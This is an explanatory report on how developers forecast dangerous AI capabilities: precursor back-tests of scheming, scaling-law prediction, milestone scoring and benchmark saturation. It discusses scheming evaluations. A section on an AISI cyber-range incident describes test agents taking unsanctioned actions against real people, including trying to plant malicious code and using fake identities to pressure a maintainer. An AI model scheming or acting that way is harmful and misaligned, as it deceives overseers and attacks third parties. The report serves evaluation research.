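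Even this result overstates how useful the precursor tasks would have been as a warning, because the lab already had the scheming scores. In May 2024 nobody could have known to trust the easy versions, and a cautious developer might well have preferred the hard ones because they seemed more realistic.

### How a pair of thresholds produces a miss

A developer needs a timely alert, not an exact prediction of the target score. Apollo Research therefore paired each of ten alert thresholds on the precursors with each of ten thresholds on the scheming tests, giving 100 pairs at each difficulty level. For each pair, it counted how often a model stayed below the precursor threshold but exceeded the scheming threshold (a miss), and how often the reverse happened.

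The six models in this table are invented. The alert threshold is 0.4 on the precursor, and a model counts as able to scheme if it scores at least 0.2 on the target.

| Model | Precursor score | Scheming score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.00 | Correctly silent |
| B | 0.25 | 0.30 | Miss |
| C | 0.35 | 0.05 | Correctly silent |
| D | 0.45 | 0.05 | False alarm |
| E | 0.60 | 0.35 | Correct warning |
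| F | 0.70 | 0.10 | False alarm |

The test misses one of the two models that can scheme and raises a false alarm for two of the four that can't. By Bayes' rule, the absence of an alert at these rates gives no information about whether a model can scheme. Lowering the alert threshold to 0.2 catches model B but adds a false alarm for model C. Raising the scheming threshold to 0.5 also removes the miss, but only because no model scores that high.

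The lab found both problems in its real data. Some pairs of thresholds had low miss rates, but often only because the scheming threshold was very high, such as 0.85. Many pairs with a precursor threshold at or above the scheming threshold produced misses. The lab called the error rates "unacceptably bad for high-risk cases".

The misses are firmer evidence than the false alarms. Model D may have set off a false alarm, or its successor may turn out to be able to scheme, in which case the warning came early, as intended. Researchers can't tell which by comparing finished models unless they also follow each model line over time. For the same reason, the back-test doesn't measure lead time.

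### Why the precursors predicted so little

Apollo Research gives two explanations. One is that its hard precursor tasks often depended on a single unusual insight. In the email task without hints, the model has to realise that something is changing its output, which almost never happens in ordinary use. Even very capable models often didn't check for this and scored zero. The hints in the easy version removed this obstacle, which may be why the easy scores were more informative. A test on which most models score zero also can't predict differences between them.

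The other explanation is that the scheming tests measured inclination as well as ability. In June 2025, Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* found that the released version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 schemed significantly less than an early version. Further training had probably changed the model's inclinations much more than its abilities. The paper also found that more capable models schemed more overall, but with large differences between tasks.

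Other researchers have found only a weak correlation between models' ability and their inclination to act safely. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tested eight models that operate a phone for the user. Their performance on ordinary tasks correlated at 0.906 with whether they took any relevant action at a risky moment, but at only 0.239 with whether that action was safe. Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 performed almost equally on ordinary tasks (53.0% and 52.8%), but 88.0% of Claude's relevant actions were safe, compared with 31.4% of MobileAgent's. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of about 0.10 between models' scores on a public ranking of general quality and their safety.

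Lack of inclination can explain why a model with high precursor scores didn't scheme. But a model that schemed despite low scores was clearly able to, so either the precursor tasks mismeasured the skill, hints in the scheming tests supplied it, or scheming doesn't require it. For example, a model told to ask whether its goals match its developers' doesn't have to think of the question itself, so it may need less self-reasoning than the designers assumed.

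The scheming scores may also be wrong. The forum post *scheming evals mislead in both directions* argues that a single number for in-context scheming isn't safe to report alone, because the low-effort measures behind it fail in ways people notice only by reading the transcripts. A precursor could look like a worse predictor than it is if researchers compare it with a faulty target score.

The back-test is therefore strong evidence against these particular tasks and weaker evidence against precursors for other dangers. Apollo Research still thinks testers can usefully separate a model's ability from its inclination for AI research and sabotage. For hacking, too, a developer mainly wants to know what a model can do if someone directs it to.

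### What a general ability score already predicts

Precursor tasks take months to design, while general benchmark scores are available for almost every model. If general scores predict a dangerous ability equally well, the precursor adds no predictive value. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analyzed standard benchmark results for 77 open models from 21 families. It used principal component analysis, which looks for a few weighted combinations of scores that capture most of the differences between models. The first component was close to an average of all the benchmarks and explained nearly 80% of the variation. The first three together explained about 97%.

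They then predicted a model's success rate y on a new task from its three component scores, S₁, S₂ and S₃:

log(y / (1 − y)) ≈ α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃

The left side turns a success rate into an unbounded scale, so a steady increase on the right produces an S-shaped curve in y. When models seem to fail a task completely and then suddenly succeed, they may just have reached the steep part of the curve. Ruan and colleagues estimated the α and β values from weaker models and tested the predictions on stronger ones. For several tasks that other researchers had called unpredictable, they often forecast when success rates would start to rise sharply, using only models that scored slightly above chance. They also predicted GPT-4's scores on two benchmarks for AI agents from much weaker models, although the agent tests held out only GPT-4 and Claude 2. They published their formulas in May 2024, and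 by September these had also worked for newly released models such as Llama 3.1 405B.

Later work supports the main pattern with newer models. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) assembled scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two numbers per model were enough to reconstruct most of the scores. It then predicted scores for 27 models using only data from models released earlier and a few of each new model's own scores. The median error was 9.20 points with one such score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

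A median error of under five points is good enough for deciding which benchmarks to run, but it is less reassuring for an early warning, because half the errors are larger and a few are very large. A dangerous ability that jumps ahead of general ability would produce one of those very large errors. A benchmark called "Safety" was also among the five that depended least on general ability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) similarly found, across 56 benchmarks, that tests claiming to measure the same ability tend to rank models in the same order, but tests claiming to measure the same aspect of safety don't, perhaps because each aspect covers several different things.

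Researchers disagree about what the general component is. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that it mostly reflects model size, and that the method of Ruan and colleagues overfits the benchmarks it starts from. An alternative model that separates size from ability gave better predictions on held-out benchmarks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that only the first component clearly rises with training compute, while the second and third barely change. Precursor and target scores could therefore rise together just because larger models do better at both.

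### Whether the precursor adds anything

Researchers can check this with a partial correlation, which measures how closely precursor and target scores move together once general ability is taken out of both. If r(P,T) is the correlation between precursor and target, and r(P,G) and r(T,G) are their correlations with general ability, then:

partial correlation = (r(P,T) − r(P,G) × r(T,G)) / √((1 − r(P,G)²)(1 − r(T,G)²))

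With Apollo Research's figures, r(P,G) × r(T,G) is 0.816 × 0.412, so precursor and scheming scores would correlate at about 0.34 even if general ability were all they shared. A correlation of 0.5 would leave a partial correlation of only 0.31 after controlling for general ability. With 22 models, the original correlation would have to be about 0.56 for the partial correlation to be statistically significant. The lab's regressions compared precursors with scheming directly, so they don't show whether the precursors added anything to the general index, but their low scores make a large contribution unlikely.

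*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) made this adjustment for three safety benchmarks. A combined score from two knowledge tests correlated at 0.60 with how often models completed ordinary customer service tasks, and none of the safety benchmarks detectably improved that prediction. However, with a sample of about 20 models, the study could reliably detect only partial correlations above roughly 0.62, so it could have missed a useful contribution. Models' scores for refusing harmful multi-step tasks still correlated strongly after the adjustment with their resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training (partial correlation 0.72). Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, which suggests that a precursor is most likely to improve a prediction when it closely resembles the target.

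If a dangerous capability requires a particular skill, failing a component precursor for that skill can rule the capability out, even if the precursor doesn't improve predictions on average. But one model that fails the precursor and succeeds at the target task is enough to refute the claim that the skill, as tested, is necessary, provided neither result is a measurement error.

### How to run a back-test

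Several of these studies suggest how to make the next back-test more informative:

1. Choose the alert threshold and the target threshold before looking at the target scores. Ruan and colleagues published their formulas before the new models came out, so they couldn't adjust them afterwards.
2. Give every model the same tools, number of attempts and elicitation on both tests, and record a general ability score as well.
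3. Use only information that was available at the time. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, divided 38 models into four groups by release date. They fitted their forecast to the first group and tested it on the second, then fitted it to the first two and tested it on the third, and so on. They also left the benchmark they were predicting out of the general score.
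4. Count misses and false alarms at the chosen thresholds, and measure how long each model line took to get from the precursor to the target.
5. Compare the precursor with simpler predictors. For Pimpale and colleagues, general ability gave a typical error of 0.068 on a scale from 0 to 1, training compute gave 0.102 and release date gave 0.146. A precursor that can't beat the general score has not earned its cost as a predictor.
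6. Repeat the analysis with different sets of models. Wang and colleagues first saw a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks in seven models, but with 18 models it was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other.

A back-test also needs some models that have reached the target and some that haven't. For the most severe dangers, researchers may have no models that have reached the target, and can then only back-test precursors against a milder version of it.

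### Testing the target directly

Apollo Research recommends that evaluators try to test the target capability directly before they settle for a precursor. A direct test doesn't depend on a theory about which skill comes first. Apollo had direct tests of scheming just seven months after it built the precursor tests. It accepts that direct tests aren't always possible. For instance, nobody should ask a model to help release a real pathogen. A direct test may also give no warning, since a model that passes it already has the capability.

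Some direct tests can cause harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of seven models on two ranges in July 2026. To find out what the models could do for a capable attacker, AISI had given them access to the open internet and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

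In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of noticing unusual traffic. It found no evidence of harm outside the test, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented such harm.

The institute then paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says it resumed most testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and changing how it designs tests. By early December it had results from direct testing again. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest range AISI had built.

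The incident supports better containment more strongly than it supports replacing direct tests with precursors. AISI had given the agents the internet access they used, so they did not break out of their test environment. A precursor task with the same access could also have gone wrong. Still, tests of whole attacks carry more risk because they are long, hard and realistic. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions, and in some runs a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules.

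Precursor tasks are useful alongside direct tests because evaluators can keep running these small tasks in a closed environment while they pause the riskier tests. They can also use the results to decide how much containment a direct test needs. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models and admits that it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. An alert threshold on a precursor could have required AISI to review the decision before the next direct test.

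## Experiments with partial credit and continuous scores

In Apollo Research's back-test, many models scored zero on the hardest precursor tasks. A developer can't tell from a zero whether a model came close or came closer than the model before it. Researchers have therefore tried to learn more from failed attempts, for example by giving credit for the parts of a task that a model completes.

### How pass-fail scoring hides progress

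As in the reinforcement learning experiments on long tasks, steady improvement on single steps can produce a sudden jump in success on the whole task. A pass-fail score hides the improvement that comes before the jump. If a task requires ten independent steps and a model has a chance p of getting each one right, its chance of completing the task is p¹⁰.

| Chance per step | Whole-task success | Average steps completed before the first failure | Chance of no success in 20 attempts |
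|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1.0 | 98% |
| 70% | 3% | 2.3 | 56% |
| 90% | 35% | 5.9 | under 0.1% |
| 95% | 60% | 7.6 | under 0.1% |

If the first three rows were successive models and a developer gave each one 20 attempts, the first would almost certainly fail every time, and the second probably would too. The third would succeed about seven times. On a pass-fail score, the ability would seem to appear suddenly in the third model. But the average number of completed steps more than doubles with each model, so a developer who recorded it would have seen the improvement one model earlier.

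Real steps are not independent. An agent may notice a mistake and correct it, or one early mistake may ruin everything that follows.

### The dispute over sudden emergence

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters.

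Another of their examples shows how such a jump can mislead developers. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and without the suggested design changes.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps come from the scoring. They found that over 92% of the abilities labelled emergent in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language-model tests, appeared under just two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the output matches the target exactly, and the other only if the model gives its highest probability to the right option.

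"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored GPT-3 models' answers to arithmetic problems by counting how many tokens were wrong. With this scoring, performance improved steadily as models got larger, instead of jumping suddenly. The paper also used larger tests. On a test of 100 problems, the lowest possible score above zero is 1%, so a model that succeeds once in a thousand tries usually scores zero. On the larger tests, even the smallest models did better than chance.

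Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and found it incomplete, because jumps also appear on classification tasks, where a model gives a single answer and there are no per-step success rates to multiply. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, objected that a smooth score can improve without the model getting better at the task. One score they criticized was the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used. It adds up the squared gaps between a model's probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. On four-option questions whose correct answers are evenly spread, a model that always puts all its probability on the first option averages 1.5, and a model that gives every option 25% averages 0.75. The second model's score is half the first's, although neither model uses the questions.

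Other jumps remain under continuous scores. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues still found them on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, when they scored models by probability. They add that the result that matters for policy may be pass-fail. One example is whether a break-in succeeds.

In a follow-up, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain why multiple-choice scores are especially hard to predict. They traced how a benchmark converts a model's probabilities into a score. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer correlated with training compute at above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When they measured that probability relative to the other options, only 40% of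 questions had a correlation that high, and accuracy correlated with compute even less.

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to forecast because researchers must also predict how the probabilities of the wrong options change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model gives the right option a probability of 4% and the most likely wrong option 3%, with the rest going to text that isn't among the options. A larger model gives them 10% and 15%. The right option's probability is higher, but the larger model chooses the wrong option. Using the Brier score did not solve this problem.

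Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, propose that chance plays a large part in whether a model of a given size gains a capability. They trained hundreds of small models on addition, varying only the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. At many sizes, some models could add numbers longer than any they had trained on and others could not, with few in between. As size increased, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. They found a similar split in 80 runs that each reset the last layer of a small language model and trained the model further. That split remained when they used a continuous score.

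If this also happens in the largest models, a model's failure on a precursor test may be partly due to an unlucky training run, and the developer's next model could succeed without being much larger. Nobody can easily check whether it does happen, because developers train each frontier model only once.

Forecasts made from training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, often go wrong for other reasons too. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18, or 39%. On the other 28, scores jumped, fell, rose and fell, varied erratically or showed no trend. The set-up also mattered. One study had found a clean trend on CommonsenseQA, while another, which offered fewer answer choices, found that scores went up and down.

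The 39% comes from a single earlier study, so other sets of tasks might give a different share. Ruan and colleagues also had some success predicting scores from other benchmarks instead of from training loss, which makes the figure less discouraging. But a developer can't assume that a dangerous capability will be among the predictable tasks.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that carefully chosen metrics reduce irregular scaling but don't eliminate it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), likewise finds that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others. A jump in a pass-fail score is therefore weak evidence of a jump in ability until someone has tried a finer score and a larger test. Even if the finer score rises smoothly, success at the whole task may still come suddenly.

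### Google DeepMind's milestones and bits of help

In 2024, Phuong and her colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed ways to estimate a model's chance of completing a task it had never completed. In her talk that year, Phuong said the company hoped to plot such a measure over time and predict when a model would trigger an alert.

The first method divides a task into milestones. To set up a Bitcoin wallet, for instance, an agent has to download the software, create the wallet and generate an address. Testers start the agent at each milestone as if it had completed the earlier ones, count how often it succeeds, and multiply the results:

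chance of completing the task = chance of milestone 1 × chance of milestone 2 given milestone 1 × … × chance of the last milestone given all the others

Suppose an agent has ten attempts at each of four milestones and succeeds 8, 5, 2 and 1 times. Its estimated chance of completing the whole task is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.8%, or 1 in 125. If the testers had instead used the 40 attempts on the whole task, they would have had a 73% chance of seeing no successes, and only about three attempts would have reached the last milestone.

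Under this formula, an agent that fails every attempt at one milestone gets an estimate of zero, which is easy to misread. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a test in which an agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones. An agent that passes each milestone 8.8% of the time would still get this result in about one of every 40 such tests, so testers who want 97.5% confidence can't rule out a pass rate that high.

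The danger from such an agent depends on whether it keeps its progress. If every failure sends it back to the start, its chance of finishing stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. If it keeps every milestone it has passed, its chance stays below 1% for only 10 attempts and reaches about 65% after 50. Hackers often keep their progress, since a stolen password still works after the next step fails. The calculation also assumes that the agent does no better in real use than in the test, and the test can't confirm this assumption.

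When an agent gets stuck at a milestone, testers can turn to the second method, called expert best-of-N. At every step, the model writes N possible continuations, and the testers rank them by how probable the model finds them. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first one that seems to make progress. If it is number i on the list, the method counts the expert's help as:

help = log₂(i(i + 1)) bits

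The top choice counts as 1 bit of help, the second as 2.6 bits and the third as 3.6. Testers estimate the model's chance of succeeding without help by starting at 1 and halving once for every bit in the total. This is the same as multiplying together 1/(i(i + 1)) for all the steps, where i is the rank of the choice the expert picked. If the expert picks numbers 1, 3, 1 and 2 in a four-step task, the model has needed 8.2 bits of help, and its estimated chance is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/2 × 1/6, or 1 in 288.

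If even this fails, the testers write out a human solution and measure how much probability the model gives to it.

### A test of both methods

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, checked both methods on ten harmless tasks that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 could sometimes complete, so that they could compare the estimates with actual success rates. They ran each whole task 100 times and each milestone 100 times. The expert method took so much human work that they ran it only three times per task. These are five of the ten results:

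| Task | Actual success rate | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a short program, run it and change it again | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Calculate a Fibonacci number and use the result | 29% | 25% | 1.7% |
| Follow a trail of puzzles through folders | 79% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Calculate quantities of freon | 91% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Keep doubling a number | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |

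Both methods underestimated the success rate on all ten tasks. For seven of the tasks, the actual rate was outside the 97.5% confidence interval of the milestone estimate. When Højmark and colleagues counted a run as successful only if the agent had submitted every milestone correctly and in order, only one actual rate was outside the interval. The multiplication was therefore sound, and the errors arose mostly because agents reached the right answer by another route. Component precursors carry the same risk.

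The expert method's formula is flawed because each choice the expert makes adds at least 1 bit, even if almost any continuation would make progress. Each bit halves the estimate, so eight trivial steps in a row reduce it to 1 in 256, or 0.4%, which matches the result for the doubling task. An easy task with many steps can therefore get the same score as a hard task with few, so no correction to the formula can turn bits into reliable probabilities.

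These errors are in the dangerous direction for an early warning. If a developer had set an alert at an estimated success rate of 50%, the milestone method would have given no warning for the folder task, although the agent completed it 79% of the time. The method's largest error, a factor of 30, was on the task that the agent rarely completed, and the method is meant to estimate rare successes. However, that is only one task, and most of the others were much easier for the models than a dangerous task would be.

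An estimate that is too low by the same factor for every model could still be useful for following a trend. But more capable models may find more routes that the testers didn't think of, in which case the estimates would fall further below the true values just as the warning became important.

### Finding an ability before it is reliable

Fine-tuning can bring out an ability in models that would otherwise be too weak to show it. Snell and colleagues used this to predict when larger models would acquire the ability without fine-tuning. They took checkpoints of open models that still scored at chance level, fine-tuned copies on different numbers of examples, and recorded the training loss at which each group began to improve. More examples moved this point towards weaker models, according to the formula:

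E = k × (log D)^α + C

Here E is the loss at which the ability appears and D is the number of fine-tuning examples. The researchers estimated k, α and C from the weak models. They then set D to the few examples in an ordinary prompt, which gave the loss at which a model should be able to do the task without fine-tuning.

The method was tested on four benchmarks for which the point where the ability appears was already known. In some cases it predicted the ability using models trained with a quarter of the compute needed for it to appear. Anthropic's 2023 plan called for tests at every fourfold increase in compute, so at best a developer would learn at one test what to expect by the next. The developer also needs training examples of the task, which may be scarce or unsafe to collect for a dangerous capability. But fine-tuning can be valuable even without the forecast, because it can show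 what an attacker who obtains the model's weights could fine-tune it to do.

The other approach is to look for successes too rare to show up in an ordinary test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied requests that almost always fail, such as attempts to get instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They estimated each request's chance of producing the harmful output, then used the ten highest chances in a small sample to forecast the highest chance in a much larger sample.

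In their model, each tenfold increase in the number of requests shrinks the logarithm of the highest success rate among them by the same factor. Suppose the most effective of 100 requests works once in a million tries (10⁻⁶), and the most effective of 1,000 works once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If the pattern continues, the most effective of 10,000 requests will work about once in 460 tries, and the most effective of 100,000 about once in 60.

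The researchers used 900 requests to forecast the result for 90,000, and the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of misuse cases. Across all tests, their forecasts of the highest chance were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. That is a better record for safety than either Google DeepMind method had, although the tasks were quite different.

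The forecast predicts what the same model will do with more use, not what the next model will do. It also assumes that real requests resemble those in the sample, but attackers learn from their failures and try something else. Still, the forecast can reveal a skill that is not yet reliable, as allowing many attempts at a puzzle can.

### When partial credit misleads

A model can earn partial credit for steps that don't lead to a valid result. *ClinLens* (2026) tested AI agents on the analysis of patient records, with six checks in a fixed order. Of 1,010 submissions, 92% passed the first check and 89% also passed the second, on selecting the right patients. Only 6% passed the third, on selecting the right episodes of care, and none passed the fifth, on the analysis itself. If each check were worth a sixth of the marks, the agents would have averaged at least 31% without producing a valid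 analysis. Marking only the final answer would also have been misleading, since 5.4% of the answers were correct even though none came from a valid analysis.

Testers can avoid some of this by reporting where attempts end. *RangeFactory* (2026), which builds simulated networks for hacking tests, records the share of runs that reach each objective and, among those, the share that go on to the next. Separating the two can change how testers interpret a failure. In *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash at first seemed bad at reusing what it had obtained earlier in a security task, but in most of the failed runs it had never obtained what it needed to reuse.

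Even when a partial score tracks real progress, a developer has to establish how it relates to the threshold capability. In the ten-step example, a model that completes 5.9 steps on average finishes the whole task 35% of the time, but only because every step is equally hard. If the last step were much harder than the others, a model with the same average could almost never finish. Wei and colleagues had this problem with six BIG-Bench tasks. The models' loss on the correct answers improved steadily even while their ordinary scores stayed near chance, but the researchers could not use this to predict the model size at which the ordinary scores would jump. Until some models have completed the whole task, a developer can use a partial score to see that its models are improving, but has to rely on judgement to decide which score should trigger an alert.

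## How graded task series run out of difficulty

Testers can arrange many separate tasks from easy to hard, instead of dividing one task into steps, and see how far a model gets. If the hardest tasks come close to the threshold capability, a model's place in the series shows how near it is to that capability, and the developer can set an alert threshold partway up. The method stops working at saturation, when models score so high that the test no longer distinguishes between them. By early 2026, models had reached or nearly reached the top of well-known series in hacking, biology and software engineering.

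### Three ways to order the tasks

Experts can sort tasks into tiers by the training a person would need to solve them. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on three tiers of capture-the-flag challenges, hacking puzzles in which the solver has to find a hidden piece of text. The easy tier, InterCode-CTF, was at undergraduate level, an in-house set was at graduate level, and puzzles from Hack The Box, a training site for hackers, were at professional level. Tiers take little work to set up, but three broad tiers give only a rough measure of a model's ability.

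METR uses a finer measure of difficulty, the time a skilled person needs to complete a task. It pays professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempt each task. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no valid human times and used an expert's estimate instead.

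Testers can also rank tasks by the share of earlier models that pass each one. Stanford AIMS Lab has sorted the 40 puzzles of Cybench this way, using results from eight models. This avoids guessing which tasks are hard for models, which can go wrong. In the lab's data, for example, models scored close to zero on a forensics puzzle labelled "difficulty=0". But the method can't rank tasks that no model has passed, and a developer needs those tasks for the top of the series.

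Tasks ordered by how hard they are for people may not be in order of difficulty for a model. Nguyen and Fithian compared METR's human completion times with the results of 26 models. Over the whole range, tasks that took people longer were also harder for models, but between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for models hardly changed. A tenfold increase in human time from 3 to 30 minutes therefore added much less difficulty for models than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

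A flat stretch like this could make an early warning useless. If the alert threshold were at one end of it and the threshold capability at the other, a small gain in ability would take a model across the whole safety buffer. Nguyen and Fithian warn that there may be other flat or steep stretches among longer tasks, where nobody has yet looked. The link between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is can also be weak throughout a subject, as METR found for questions about videos.

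### Why a near-perfect score hides so much

Item-response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams, puts tasks and test-takers on a single scale. In its simplest form:

chance of passing = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty passes half the time. Each extra point of ability multiplies its odds of passing by about 2.7. Suppose a series has ten tasks at each of three difficulties:

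| Model's ability | Difficulty 0 | Difficulty 2 | Difficulty 4 | Average passes out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 5% | 10.5 |
| 3 | 95% | 73% | 27% | 19.5 |
| 7 | 99.9% | 99.3% | 95% | 29.4 |
| 9 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 29.9 |
| 12 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 99.97% | 30.0 |

A model at ability 3 passes nine more tasks on average than a model at ability 1, but a model at 9 passes only half a task more than a model at 7, which is less than a single run's score varies by chance. If the threshold capability were at 8, a model just below it, at 7, would have a 57% chance of passing all 30 tasks, and a model far above it, at 12, would almost certainly pass them all. A task of difficulty 10 would separate these two models, because the weaker one would pass it 5% of the time and the stronger one 88%, but this series has no such task.

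Adding easy tasks barely helps. The forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that Claude Opus 4.6 passed 98% of METR's 82 shortest tasks, so they provide almost no information about its ability. By the formula above, 82 tasks at a 98% pass rate measure a model's ability about as precisely as six or seven tasks at a 50% pass rate.

### Hacking puzzles and simulated attacks

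Cybench appeared in 2024 with 40 puzzles from four hacking competitions. According to AI World, the hardest took teams of human experts nearly 25 hours, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, scored 17%. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 89% in November 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached about 100% in February 2026. Sources disagree on whether Opus 4.6 did this in one try per puzzle or needed up to 30. Mythos Preview, which followed in April, solved every puzzle it was given on the first try, but *Section 3*, an online summary of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's report on that model, says Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 because of technical constraints. Anthropic had already called Cybench "no longer useful for tracking capability progression" when it released Opus 4.6.

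Testers were by then also using CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which a model must reproduce known flaws in real open-source software. In *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, the security company depthfirst considers the benchmark's main level saturated too, even though scores are below 100%, because some of the remaining failures don't reflect a lack of skill. If 10% of tasks are faulty, the real ceiling is 90%, and a developer who sees a score of 88% may wrongly think the test can still measure much more improvement.

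Saturated tests misled people about how Mythos Preview compared with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that the April version of Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits, but scores on many of the first benchmarks used to compare the two models were close to the maximum. Some observers had also seen results for an earlier version, which really was about as good as GPT-5.5.

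Simulations of whole attacks stayed difficult only a little longer. AISI measures the length, in human time, of the hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled about every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend, and that a new version of Mythos completed all of AISI's attack simulations. By early December models had also beaten the harder range that AISI built next.

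### Biology question sets

In July 2024 the research organisation FutureHouse released LAB-Bench, a set of questions on practical biology that covers skills such as interpreting laboratory protocols, working with DNA sequences and planning cloning experiments. By early 2025 Open Philanthropy was citing it as an example of a benchmark at or near saturation, because a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had equalled or beaten humans in two of its five categories.

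This is a looser meaning of saturation, since models still had room to improve. But once models match experts in a category, a developer can no longer use its questions to show that a model lacks an expert's skill.

Developers replaced LAB-Bench gradually, and in 2025 Anthropic and Google DeepMind still used parts of it. OpenAI made LAB-Bench's protocol questions open-ended, so that a model could not guess the right option, and added a test based on mistakes from real laboratory work. These questions are harder, but a model still answers them in writing.

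### METR's time horizons

METR introduced its measure in March 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR fits a curve to the model's results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, and METR estimates α and β for each model. The 50% horizon is the time at which the right side equals zero. If α is 4.2 and β is 0.6, for example, the horizon is 128 minutes. The same model would have an 80% chance of success on a task of about 26 minutes.

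The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of passing each two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always passed about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, never passed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

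Models outgrew the tasks within a year. In January 2026 METR released a larger suite, called Time Horizon 1.1, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described it as nearly saturated. Also in January, Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, up from about 5 hours for Opus 4.5. In early March, after Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, she withdrew the forecast as too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

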